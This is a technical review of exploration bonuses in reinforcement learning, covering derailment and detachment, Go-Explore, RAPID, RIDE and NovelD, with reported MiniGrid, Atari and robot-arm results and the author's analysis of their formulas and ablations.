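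With episodic novelty, the agent receives a bonus on the way to the frontier in every episode, but the network can still lose the ability to navigate the left corridor. The bonus is also no larger for a square beyond the frontier than for one the agent has crossed thousands of times in earlier episodes.

### The way back

Agents with an exploration bonus usually discover unfamiliar states through random actions, and the bonus then rewards them for returning. Derailment occurs when the random actions prevent them from returning.

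Randomness is often added by replacing the policy's choice at each step with a random action, with a small probability ε. Suppose a frontier is 100 steps away and ε is 5%. The chance of getting there without any random actions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If ε is 1%, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

These figures overstate the danger. A random action is sometimes the right one, and with MiniGrid's seven actions this raises the 0.6% to about 1.3%. More importantly, the agent can correct many disturbances. If it turns the wrong way in an empty corridor, it can turn back and lose only a few steps, provided it has learned what to do from there and has enough time left. A disturbance is harmful when the agent can't undo it, for example beside lava, in the middle of a jump or while gripping an object. If only ten of the 100 steps are like that, an agent with ε at 5% still has a 60% chance of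 arriving.

Lowering ε makes the return easier but leaves less exploration for afterwards. With ε at 1%, the agent takes about one random action in its first 100 steps beyond the frontier. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that starting with a high ε and reducing it during training, as designers often do, has the same problem. The agent can't reach a distant state that requires precise actions until ε is low, and by then it hardly explores when it gets there. They conclude that the agent should act with little randomness in familiar places and a lot in new ones.

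A policy that assigns probabilities to actions could learn by itself to be nearly deterministic in familiar states and more random elsewhere. But neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, so the policy may also be nearly deterministic in unfamiliar states, where the agent should try different actions. Designers therefore often reward the policy for spreading its probabilities over several actions. This reward applies along the whole route, so it increases exploration at the frontier but also the risk of derailment on the way there.

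### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring and keeps a record of where the agent can return to. The basic version relies on a simulator that can save its complete state and load it again later. It repeats the first five of these steps many times before moving on to the last:

1. **Group states into cells.** Two states belong to the same cell if they look similar enough. In Atari games, the 2019 version shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few brightness levels, and the 2021 version adjusts these settings as it goes. A designer who knows the game can use the room number and the agent's position instead.
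2. **Select a cell from the archive.** The archive holds every cell found so far, with a saved simulator state and the best sequence of actions leading to it. In most of the 2021 experiments, a cell's weight in the random draw was 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier exploration rounds that visited the cell.
3. **Return to it.** The algorithm loads the saved state, which takes no actions and therefore cannot go wrong.
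4. **Explore from there.** The agent takes 100 random actions in Atari. It repeats its previous action with a probability of 95%, so that it moves in a consistent direction instead of jittering on the spot.
5. **Update the archive.** The algorithm adds each new cell. If it finds a better way to a known cell, with a higher score or fewer steps, it replaces the old one.
6. **Robustify.** The saved action sequences work only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. The algorithm therefore trains a neural network to achieve the same result when the game randomly repeats actions. It starts the agent near the end of a successful sequence and moves the starting point back each time the agent matches the original score.

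Go-Explore's selection weight has almost the same form as a count bonus, but Go-Explore uses it to choose where to start instead of adding it to the reward. No cell's weight ever falls to zero, and no network has to store the value of a frontier or the way to it, so this prevents detachment as long as the cells distinguish the places that matter. Go-Explore prevents derailment by loading a saved state.

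In *policy-based* Go-Explore, the agent has to return to a cell through its own actions. Ecoffet and colleagues train a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a target cell as an extra input. Such policies often fail when the target is far away, so the agent follows the stored route cell by cell and earns a reward for each part it completes. If it takes too long to reach the next cell, the algorithm gradually makes its actions more random, so the agent explores on the way back only when it seems to be stuck.

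### Atari scores and a robot arm

The first results, in 2019, were far above anything that bonuses had achieved. On Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues reported an average of 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge, when the best agents with bonuses averaged about 11,500. The 2021 version was the first to be tested on all eleven Atari games that researchers considered hard to explore or that algorithms still played worse than people. These are some of its scores after robustification:

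| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

Go-Explore's average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million, when its cells were based on rooms, positions and keys. Policy-based Go-Explore, which used similar cells but never loaded a saved state, averaged 97,728 on the same game and 20,093 on Pitfall, so the method's success doesn't depend entirely on loading saved states.

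These scores don't show that detachment and derailment had held earlier agents back. Go-Explore differs from those agents in many other ways, including exploring without randomly repeated actions and training for about 30 billion frames on most games. At about the same time, in 2020, Agent57 exceeded human scores on all the Atari games by combining lifetime and episodic novelty. It used 100 billion frames, and its developers tested it without randomly repeated actions, which makes the games easier. But it scored 18,756 on Pitfall without returning to saved states, so an agent can succeed on that game with a novelty bonus.

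A test with a simulated robot arm gives a fairer comparison. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which had latched doors. It was rewarded only for putting the object on the target shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with an agent that received a count bonus of 1/√N for the same cells that Go-Explore used. Each cell was defined by the gripper's position, whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object, and the state of any doors.

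Go-Explore found a way to fill the target shelf in every run within 20 million frames of exploration. After robustification, 198 of 200 runs produced a reliable policy. The count-based agent had discovered only a fraction of the cells after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration took. Ecoffet and colleagues let it continue to 2 billion frames, in ten runs per shelf, and it never found a reward. Both agents used the same cells, so a better feature map can't explain Go-Explore's success.

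### Was it derailment?

In the supplementary information to the 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 of the count-based runs to find out where they went wrong. They divided picking up the object into three stages: touching it with one side of the gripper, grasping it with both sides, and lifting it. The arm touched and grasped the object in all 20 runs, but in 18 of them the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. In one of the remaining two runs, the arm never lifted the object. In the other, it did, but the count for lifting was less than a tenth of the count for grasping.

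The agent discovered how to grasp but rarely did it again. A lack of incentive probably does not explain this, because a count ten times lower makes the bonus about 3.2 times as large, and the cells for grasping often had some of the largest bonuses. This is evidence against detachment, at least in the sense of a used-up bonus, and is consistent with derailment.

But the counts don't show that random actions broke the grip. The agent may have failed to learn a difficult movement from a few lucky examples, which would produce the same counts. A more direct test would switch off the randomness in a trained agent and check whether it grasps the object reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues describe their finding as evidence of "possible derailment".

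The two papers offer even weaker evidence for detachment. Ecoffet and colleagues introduced it as a hypothesis in 2019, with a drawing of an agent between two mazes that they labelled hypothetical. They presented it as a hypothesis again in 2021, with a similar drawing. They didn't track an agent that reached a frontier, left it and then failed to find it again. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* reports that agents with a bonus had trouble getting back to promising states, but either detachment or derailment could explain this. The NovelD paper later used four corridors for a more specific test.

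### Exploring after arrival

Ecoffet and colleagues also never tested how much the agent gains by exploring after reaching its target. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) isolated this step, which they call post-exploration, in *First Go, then Post-Explore*. Their agent chose a state it had seen before, favoring rarely visited ones, and tried to reach it with a goal-conditioned policy. The episode ended on arrival in one version and after a fixed number of more, random actions in the other.

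The experiments used three small MiniGrid tasks and two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The evaluation turned exploration off and measured how well the agent could reach states throughout the environment. The extra random actions from post-exploration counted towards the training budget, so the version that used it had no advantage in total steps.

Post-exploration helped in all five tasks. In a four-room map, the agent without it spent most of its first 200,000 steps around the starting room and barely entered the farthest room. Over the same period, the agent with it explored three rooms thoroughly and began on the fourth. In the MuJoCo tasks, the two versions performed about equally well at the start, when neither could reach its targets, and at the end, when both had seen everything.

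This supports the half of Go-Explore's method that explores after reaching a target. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of returning without exploration, because both versions still took exploratory actions on the way. It also provides little evidence about changing layouts. Two of the MiniGrid tasks had generated layouts, but Yang and colleagues averaged their results over ten separately drawn maps, apparently training a new agent on each one.

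### When the layout changes

Go-Explore's archive describes one map. For example, it might contain a cell 12 squares east and seven squares north of the start, with a sequence of 40 actions that leads there. In a newly generated maze, those actions may take the agent into a wall, and the cell may be inside one. Loading the saved simulator state avoids both problems only because it restores the old maze.

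A designer who controls the random seed can save it with each cell. The algorithm can then explore one maze thoroughly before moving to the next, and use the successful sequences from many mazes to train a single policy. The number of frames needed grows with the number of mazes. Go-Explore used 20 million frames to explore with the robot arm. At 20 million frames per maze, 1,000 mazes would take 20 billion frames before robustification began.

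Such sequences also give an agent no examples of how to search for the goal. Go-Explore prefers short routes, and the shortest route through a maze goes straight to the goal. An agent in an unfamiliar maze can't know where the goal is, so it has to look into side rooms and turn back from dead ends.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a related problem, using the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road. By repeatedly saving its progress and trying again, Go-Explore can find a lucky path between the cars. It then discards the longer route over a bridge, although only the bridge works reliably when the traffic changes. They suggest running the exploration phase many times with different seeds to identify reliable routes, but didn't test this.

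A goal-conditioned policy remains more useful when the layout changes because it can reuse learned skills, such as crossing a certain kind of obstacle, instead of rediscovering them through random actions. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, exploring with the policy led to more than four times as many new cells as exploring at random. However, both games have fixed layouts, and the targets were positions in particular rooms. In generated mazes, the designer would need targets that make sense in any maze, such as "the next closed door", and the agent would still have to find that door.

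When layouts change and a maze never comes back, the agent has no reason to remember a frontier in it, so detachment from a particular place no longer matters. The agent can still lose a skill, such as opening locked doors, if it stops practising. A lifetime bonus can also run out when mazes have new layouts but familiar content. Derailment remains possible, since the agent still has to pass the first nine doors before it can explore the tenth room. It may be less severe, because an agent trained in many mazes has had to learn to act from many positions.

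### Ranking whole episodes

*Rank the Episodes* offers a way to remember good exploration without returning to an old map. Its method, RAPID, saves examples of successful behaviour and trains the agent to imitate them in new mazes. Each episode receives a score:

S = w₀ × task reward + w₁ × (distinct states ÷ total states) + w₂ × average of 1/√N

The second term is the fraction of steps in an episode that took the agent to a state it had not yet visited in that episode. An agent that sees 120 distinct states in 200 steps gets 0.6, while one that keeps returning to the same few states may get 0.1. This term works in any maze, even one that never appears again. The third term is the average lifetime count bonus over the episode.

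After each round of training, RAPID proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each step of an episode, consisting of a state and the action taken there, that episode's score.
2. It adds these steps to a memory and keeps only the 10,000 with the highest scores.
3. It trains the policy to choose the stored actions in the stored states, in addition to the usual reinforcement learning.

RAPID was tested on MiniGrid tasks with generated layouts, using five runs per task. On MultiRoom-N7-S8, which has seven rooms, it needed at most a tenth as many steps as RIDE. On KeyCorridor-S4-R3, where the agent has to find a ball behind a locked door, no other method reached the goal within 20 million steps. The table shows the average of the best returns when parts of the method were removed one at a time.

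| Version | 7 small rooms | 12 large rooms | KeyCorridor-S4-R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.787 | 0.644 | 0.473 |
| No score for distinct states | 0.787 | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| No score for lifetime novelty | 0.787 | 0.633 | 0.244 |
| No task reward in the score | 0.781 | 0.613 | 0.035 |
| Score paid as a reward, no imitation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Memory without ranking | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

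In the twelve large rooms, the agent needed the score for distinct states to succeed, while lifetime novelty hardly mattered. This agrees with the earlier evidence that lifetime bonuses lose much of their value in generated mazes. In the KeyCorridor task, all three parts of the score contributed.

In the fifth row, the agent received the same score as a reward at the end of the episode and failed completely, even in the small rooms. One reason is that a single reward after hundreds of steps is sparse. Another is that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind uses each episode once and then discards it, whereas RAPID can train on a rare good episode many times. RAPID's memory therefore protects against forgetting, much as Go-Explore's archive does, but it stores behavior instead of places.

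RAPID also did fairly well without any task reward. In the twelve large rooms, its return was nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.6 when it received the task reward. It usually reached the goal but did not take the shortest route. RIDE and another method built for generated environments, AMIGo, reached the goal only occasionally under the same conditions.

The score for distinct states depends on states recurring within an episode, so every episode gets a perfect score if each observation contains a step counter. It also gives a perfect score to an agent that takes three steps into new states and dies in lava, although the MultiRoom and KeyCorridor tasks have no such hazards. *Rank the Episodes* adds that an old episode with a high score may stay in the memory long after it has stopped being a useful example. RAPID also did better than the other methods in a generated 3D maze with camera images,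 but *Rank the Episodes* did not test it on NetHack, where it expects simple counts to be a poor fit.

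## RIDE: rewarding changes the agent causes

RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, gives the agent a bonus for actions that change its surroundings. ICM, from which RIDE takes much of its method, gives a bonus for changes the agent failed to predict. An agent that has opened thousands of doors can predict the result of opening another, so ICM's bonus shrinks, but RIDE's bonus remains because the door still changes from closed to open.

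### Calculating the bonus

Raileanu and Rocktäschel train the feature map φ with the same two models as ICM. The inverse dynamics model pushes φ to represent whatever helps to tell the agent's actions apart, and the forward model pushes it towards features that are predictable. The agent then receives the distance between the vectors for an observation s and the next one, s′, divided by the square root of the episodic visit count Nₑ:

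b = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √Nₑ(s′)

If φ were trained with the forward model alone, it could give every observation the same vector. The forward model's error would then be zero, but so would every bonus. The inverse model prevents this, because it could not identify the action from two identical vectors. Learning φ was also necessary. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the distance between raw observations instead, the agent solved none of their tasks.

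The policy has its own network, and the rewards never train φ. If they did, the agent could increase its bonus without exploring, since making every vector ten times as long would make every bonus ten times as large for the same behaviour. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried sharing one representation between the policy and the bonus, and it didn't work. They don't report whether the distances grew, so the shared network may have failed for another reason, such as the policy and the bonus needing different features.

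RIDE's formula contains no lifetime count, although the method has been described as combining lifetime and episodic novelty. Training affects the bonus only by changing the state embedding φ.

### Opening a door once or 200 times

Suppose opening or closing a door changes φ by 1.0, and each step along a corridor changes it by 0.2. The agent starts in front of a closed door, which counts as its first visit to that position.

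| Behaviour | Total bonus with RIDE | Without the episodic count |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Open and close it, 10 actions | 5.9 | 10 |
| Walk through 10 new squares | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Open and close it, 200 actions | 36.3 | 200 |
| Walk through 200 new squares | 40 | 40 |

Without the count, playing with the door earns five times as much as exploring the corridor. With the count, the second opening earns 0.71, the third 0.58 and the hundredth 0.10, so 200 actions at the door earn slightly less than 200 steps along the corridor.

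However, the count doesn't completely remove the incentive to keep operating the door. Opening or closing the door earns more than a step forward until the agent has seen both the open and the closed door 25 times. With 200 steps available, the agent would maximise its total bonus by operating the door about 50 times and then walking away.

Because the counts reset, in every episode the agent also earns the full bonus for opening a useless side door. If each observation includes a step counter, Nₑ is always 1, so the division has no effect.

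In MiniGrid, RIDE counts the agent's partial views instead of complete states, according to *NovelD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a rival bonus. Two places that look the same therefore share a count. A step between two identical views earns no bonus because φ doesn't change.

### Results in MiniGrid

Raileanu and Rocktäschel compared RIDE with Count, RND and ICM on procedurally generated MiniGrid tasks, using five runs per method. All the agents learned with IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the environment in parallel. IMPALA without a bonus learned none of the tasks. The older bonuses led to optimal policies on some of the easier tasks, but RIDE needed fewer steps on every task. RIDE also succeeded on some of the hardest tasks, where the other agents had earned no reward after more than 100 million frames.

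Zhang and colleagues later ran RIDE with PPO, another widely used learning algorithm, for 120 million steps. RIDE was again the only older method to solve their room-crossing tasks, but it failed on the larger KeyCorridor mazes and on mazes where balls block the doors. It also failed on NetHack, and they report that RIDE's inventors confirmed it did not yet work there.

RIDE's advantage was much smaller in fixed environments. In a Doom map it did about as well as ICM, while the other methods failed. In the first level of Super Mario Bros, all the agents, including the one without a bonus, learned similarly good policies within a million frames.

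### Which actions earn the bonus

To see what the bonuses encouraged, Raileanu and Rocktäschel recorded the average bonus for each type of action on a map with seven small rooms. Agents trained with each of the three methods had already learned to solve this task.

| Bonus | Opening a door | Turning | Moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0071 | 0.0181 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 |
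| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 |

RIDE gave 2.7 times as much reward for opening a door as for moving forward, and almost seven times as much as for turning. On a map with twelve large rooms, opening a door earned 3.6 times as much as moving forward. This suits a task in which the agent has to open a door to reach each new room.

The pattern is much weaker in ObstructedMaze2Dlh, where the agent has to find keys inside boxes. RIDE gave bonuses of 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key and 0.0003 for other actions. RND gave 0.0034, 0.0026 and 0.0025 for the same actions. Raileanu and Rocktäschel emphasise RIDE's preference for objects, but its bonuses here are so small that rounding affects their ratios considerably. RIDE solved this maze with bonuses far smaller than RND's, so a larger bonus can't explain its success.

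RIDE also learned the noisy-TV version of the seven-room task, in which the colour-changing ball had hurt ICM's performance. Raileanu and Rocktäschel explain this by saying that φ doesn't need to represent things the agent can't influence. That doesn't quite fit this test, because the agent triggers the colour change itself, and seeing the change would help the inverse model identify the action. The forward model may have helped by discouraging features that it can't predict. The episodic counts may also have helped, because MiniGrid has only six colours, so the same views soon recur and their counts rise.

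### How much the episodic count contributes

Without the episodic count, the RIDE agent still solved the easier tasks, but more slowly, and it failed on the hardest. In the twelve-room task, the agent without the count visited at most ten different states per episode and eventually just moved back and forth between two of them. The full RIDE agent eventually visited about 100 states per episode, each one once, on its way to the goal.

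The reduced agent could sometimes escape such a loop because IMPALA also rewarded it for varying its actions. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed this reward as well, the agent settled on a poor policy or failed completely.

The agent with only the episodic count solved none of the tasks, but its bonus may have been weighted too heavily, so this result may not show that the count is useless without the distance in φ. Raileanu and Rocktäschel kept RIDE's bonus weights of 0.1 and 0.5 for this agent, although the best weight for their lifetime count bonus was 0.005. An episodic count gives a bonus of 1 for every new state, while RIDE's average bonus was below 0.05. With a weight of 0.1, ten new states would be worth as much as the largest possible task reward.

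Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, made a more useful comparison by dividing the other bonuses by the same episodic count. They trained all the agents with PPO, three runs each. The table shows how many steps, in millions, the agents needed to reach the optimal average task return.

| Bonus | 7 small rooms | 10 small rooms | 7 larger rooms | KeyCorridorS3R3 | ObstructedMaze2Dlh |
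|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE without episodic count | 4.71 | 5.29 | over 30 | 11.44 | 39.68 |
| RIDE | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.00 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
| ICM | 2.67 | over 20 | over 30 | 8.02 | 34.04 |
| ICM with episodic count | 3.25 | 1.68 | over 30 | 5.32 | 19.05 |
| RND | 3.83 | 7.84 | over 30 | 10.83 | over 50 |
| RND with episodic count | 1.41 | 1.72 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 18.54 |
| Count | 0.93 | 1.87 | over 30 | over 30 | over 50 |
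| Count with episodic count | 0.76 | 1.55 | 2.77 | 3.99 | 33.17 |

With the episodic count added, RND was faster than RIDE on all five tasks, and Count was faster on four. Much of RIDE's original lead therefore probably came from dividing by √Nₑ, which the older bonuses didn't do. The same is probably true of the earlier comparison of fixed and generated mazes, where only RIDE had an episodic component.

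The comparison has limits. With only three runs, a single failure can turn a result into "over 30". Andres and colleagues also didn't test the twelve large rooms, where RIDE's original advantage was greatest. And they chose RIDE's weight of 0.05 on the easiest task and used it on every task, whereas Raileanu and Rocktäschel had used 0.5 on the harder ones.

Andres and colleagues suggest that RIDE may be slower than ICM because it encourages the agent to keep trying every action, including the three of MiniGrid's seven that are useless in the room-crossing tasks. They expected the gap to narrow in tasks where those actions matter, but in ObstructedMaze2Dlh RIDE still needed about 60% more steps than ICM with the same count.

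### Later implementations

More recent work confirms that RIDE's ranking depends heavily on its implementation. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented eight exploration bonuses in one software library and compared the results with published ones. Its RIDE agent succeeded in 50% of episodes on the first level of Super Mario Bros, up from 23% in earlier work. On DoorKey-16x16, a MiniGrid task that requires unlocking a door, RIDE succeeded in 12%, down from 25%. ICM and RND rose from 0% to 60% on the same task, so RIDE went from the best of the three to the worst.

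RIDE did better when the Mario level changed every episode. Without task reward, RIDE and E3B were the best single bonuses, and combining them worked best overall. This suggests that RIDE serves its original purpose. However, agents in Mario make progress largely by exploring, so the result may not carry over to tasks where most new places are irrelevant.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that multiplying several bonuses together worked relatively poorly on KeyCorridor and MultiRoom tasks, because one value near zero cancels all the others. This suggests a possible problem with RIDE, which multiplies a distance by 1/√Nₑ, though they did not test RIDE itself. In an episode of 200 steps, 1/√Nₑ can't fall below 0.07, so only the distance could cancel the bonus.

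Camera images may be harder to handle, since exact views seldom recur. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a count bonus led to the best exploration in MiniGrid when the agent received symbolic descriptions of the tiles, but did much worse with colour images. They tested lifetime counts, but RIDE's episodic count would also need some way to group similar images.

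### A bonus that does not fade

Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider it an advantage that RIDE's bonus persists after long training. RIDE still rewards the agent more for opening a door than for turning on the spot, even when it has opened many similar doors. This is useful guidance in a new maze, where those doors may lead to the goal.

Zhang and colleagues see the same property as a flaw, which they call asymptotic inconsistency. Even after φ stops changing, opening a door or picking up a key still changes the state's embedding substantially, so the bonus never falls to zero. However long the agent trains, it may therefore settle on a policy that makes such changes to earn the bonus and neglects the task.

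One reply is that a small weight makes the bonus too weak to matter. In the task with seven small rooms, the agent has 140 steps, so each extra step lowers the task reward by 0.9 ÷ 140, or about 0.006. Near the goal, discounting takes away roughly another 0.008. If the averages in the table above are bonuses before weighting, a weight of 0.1 gives the agent 0.0018 for an extra step forward and 0.0049 for an extra door, both less than it loses by the delay.

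This reply is weaker when the goal is far away. At a distance of 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the same delay reduces the discounted return by only about 0.0001, which is less than the bonus for a step into a new square, so the agent would do better to collect the nearby bonuses first. The episodic count limits how long this continues, because it shrinks the bonus for nearby states with each visit.

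Another reply is that the designer can anneal the bonus, or reduce its weight during training. Andres and colleagues tested this with RIDE. One version reduced the weight on a fixed schedule, and an adaptive version reduced it when the agent's recent bonuses fell below their average over the last 1,000 batches of experience. The numbers are again how many millions of steps the agent took to reach the optimal return.

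| Weight | 7 small rooms | 10 small rooms | 7 larger rooms | KeyCorridorS3R3 | ObstructedMaze2Dlh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.00 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
| Fixed schedule | 5.20 | 5.01 | 3.73 | 6.42 | 29.27 |
| Adaptive | 2.54 | 1.60 | 3.88 | 4.70 | 28.00 |

The schedule seems to double the training time in the two easiest tasks, but this probably reflects how much results can vary with three runs. By its formula, if the schedule ran over the full budget of 20 million steps, the weight was still at about 95% of its starting value after 5 million. Only in ObstructedMaze2Dlh had the weight fallen substantially, to about half, by the time the agent reached the optimal return, and there the schedule cut training time by 5%. The adaptive version looks more promising, but an earlier form that averaged over all past experience failed on the seven larger rooms.

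RIDE's constant bonus weight is better evidence for a third reply, that the task reward outweighs the bonus once the agent finds it. RIDE reached the optimal return on all five tasks without annealing the bonus. If the bonus had pulled the agent far from the task, the return would have stayed lower. But all these tasks give more reward for finishing quickly, which discourages detours.

A fading bonus doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. ICM's bonus should shrink as its predictions improve, but when Raileanu and Rocktäschel added the task reward in Super Mario Bros, the ICM agent learned more slowly than the others and ended with a lower return. RND agents also took needless risks in Montezuma's Revenge.

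Whether a bonus fades can also depend on how the designer scales it. In *RLeXplore*, RIDE worked best when each batch of bonuses was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes the largest bonus in a batch 1, however small it was originally. The same scaling would stop an RND bonus from fading, so Zhang and colleagues' objection would apply to RND too unless the designer also reduced the bonus's weight.

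### Large changes that do not help

RIDE measures the size of a change but not its value. Raileanu and Rocktäschel acknowledge that an agent could therefore pursue large changes that are useless for the task or unsafe. They propose that future methods distinguish desirable from undesirable changes and consider effects that appear only later.

The RIDE paper tested one harmful case in MiniGrid's DynamicObstacles, where the agent has to reach a goal without touching moving obstacles. Following the obstacles could earn large bonuses, but a collision gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The agent learned to avoid them. However, the task reward explicitly penalized collisions, and ending the episode also prevented the agent from earning more bonuses. If an action broke something without any penalty in the task reward, RIDE would reward the agent for repeating it in every episode.

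## NovelD: rewarding steps from familiar to unfamiliar states

NovelD gives the agent a bonus for stepping from a familiar state into a less familiar one. The bonus is largest at the frontier and, unlike RIDE's, should fade once the agent has explored everything. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. A year later, Zhang and colleagues revised it as NovelD, short for novelty difference.

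### Calculating the bonus

If n(s) is the lifetime novelty of a state, a step from s to s′ earns

b = max[n(s′) − α·n(s), 0] on the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 on later visits

The designer chooses α, which sets how much of the old state's novelty to subtract. NovelD clips negative differences to zero, so the agent isn't penalized for walking back from a new area into a familiar one. The first-visit rule removes the bonus for repeat visits, which RIDE only shrinks, so the agent can't collect the same bonus again by stepping back and forth across the frontier.

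The formula works with any measure of novelty. The 2020 version defined novelty as 1/N and had no α, which is equivalent to α = 1. In practice, both versions use RND's prediction error. The same pair of RND networks is used for all the generated maps, while the record of first visits resets each episode. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) also uses RND where states rarely recur, and adds a language-based variant of NovelD.

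Zhang and colleagues illustrate the formula with two routes. They call a state explored if its novelty is at most m. Both routes start in a state of novelty m, but only route B leaves the explored region. The last column of the table applies the same formula with α = 0.5 and is not in their paper.

| Route | Novelty of the states after the start | RND | NovelD, α = 1 | NovelD, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
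| A | five states of m/2 | 3.5m | 0 | 1.0m |
| B | four states of m/10, then one of 2m | 3.4m | 1.9m | 2.1m |

RND gives route A a slightly larger total bonus, because the bonuses for many moderately familiar states add up to more than the bonus for a single very unfamiliar one. With α = 1, NovelD gives route A no bonus, because novelty never rises along it.

### What the bonuses add up to

Zhang and colleagues don't calculate the total bonus for an episode in general, but it follows from the formula. Suppose α is 1, there is no clipping, first-visit rule or discounting, and n stays constant during the episode. The total over T steps is then

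[n(s₁) − n(s₀)] + [n(s₂) − n(s₁)] + … + [n(s_T) − n(s_{T−1})] = n(s_T) − n(s₀)

The novelty of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The total depends only on how unfamiliar the last state is compared with the first. Crossing a corridor of 200 squares earns no more than crossing one of ten squares if the two corridors have equally unfamiliar first squares and equally unfamiliar last squares. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cancellation is incomplete, and each intermediate state contributes at most 1% of its novelty.

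Clipping raises this total because the agent is rewarded for each rise in novelty and loses nothing for each fall. On a route with novelties of 1, 5, 1, 5 and 1, the unclipped differences add up to 0 and the clipped ones to 8. The first-visit rule reduces the 8 to 4 if the agent is moving back and forth between the same two states, but has no effect if all five states are different.

This could matter in practice, because RND's error can differ between states for reasons other than the number of visits. An agent crossing 100 new squares whose novelty alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 collects a bonus of 0.2 on every second step, or about 10 in total, which is twice the bonus for a single step that raises novelty by 5.

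Zhang and colleagues found that α = 0.5 worked best, although they used α = 1 to explain the method. Without clipping, the bonus for α = 0.5 splits into two equal parts:

n(s′) − 0.5·n(s) = 0.5·n(s′) + 0.5·[n(s′) − n(s)]

Half of this bonus is an ordinary novelty bonus, and the other half is the difference in novelty between consecutive states. So an agent walking through new squares that all have novelty n still earns 0.5n per step. In the example above, the agent now earns 1.0m on route A, and five more states with novelty m/2 would raise that to 2.25m, which is more than it earns on route B. This weakens the argument that only crossing the frontier matters.

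It may also explain why α = 0.5 works better. When the agent enters a room where all the squares are equally unfamiliar, with α = 1 it gets a bonus for stepping through the door but none for going further. With α = 0.5, it gets half the novelty of each new square as a bonus, so it has a reason to search the room. The bonus is much smaller in familiar rooms, where n is small. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

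A bonus can also change which policy is best. Malegaonkar and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that a bonus reliably preserves the best policy only if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is some function of the state. The plain difference in novelty resembles this form, but the full NovelD bonus does not have it. While the bonus lasts, the agent's best policy may therefore not be the best one for the task.

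### Does NovelD prevent detachment?

Zhang and colleagues claim that NovelD eases detachment, the loss of a promising frontier, because it makes the agent explore several areas at about the same rate. The 2020 paper supports this with a calculation in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two corridors and always walks to the end. Each state gives a bonus of 1/N on its N-th visit, so the i-th trip along a corridor of length T earns T/i. After each trip, the agent moves its estimate of that corridor's value 1% of the way towards the latest total bonus. It chooses each corridor with probability proportional to its estimated value.

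Both estimates start near zero. The longer corridor's estimate rises faster, so the agent chooses that corridor more often, which raises the estimate further. With corridors of 40 and 10 squares, the agent would make about 400 trips along the longer one before becoming more likely to choose the shorter one. By then it might have tried the shorter corridor only once or twice.

With NovelD, the total bonus for walking down a corridor no longer depends on the corridor's length. After i trips, all the corridor's squares have the same count, so only the step into it earns a bonus, equal to 1/i minus the novelty of the starting square.

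To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained agents without a task reward in an environment with four corridors. The table shows visits to each corridor in thousands, averaged over four runs. Entropy measures how evenly an agent divided its visits, and is 2 when all four corridors receive the same number.

| Bonus | 40 squares | 10 squares | 30 squares | 10 squares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
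| Count | 66 | 8 | 23 | 13 | 1.06 |
| NovelD with counts | 26 | 28 | 25 | 29 | 1.97 |
| RND | 0.2 | 70 | 0.2 | 26 | 0.24 |
| NovelD with RND | 27 | 23 | 31 | 26 | 1.96 |

An entropy of 0.24 means a typical RND agent spent nearly all its time in one corridor. This corridor was short, contrary to the calculation, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the network's random starting weights. But NovelD did spread its visits far more evenly, whether it used counts or RND.

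Entropy weights all corridors equally regardless of length, which favours NovelD in this test. An agent that visited every square equally often would have an entropy of only 1.75. The NovelD agent with counts visited each square of the short corridors over four times as often as each square of the longest one.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the clipping for this test, and the same numbers appear in the 2020 paper, whose formula has no α. The agents therefore probably received the plain difference in novelty, whose intermediate terms cancel when summed along a path, rather than the bonus Zhang and colleagues recommend. The papers are also inconsistent about the length of training, which they give as both 600 and 3,000 episodes.

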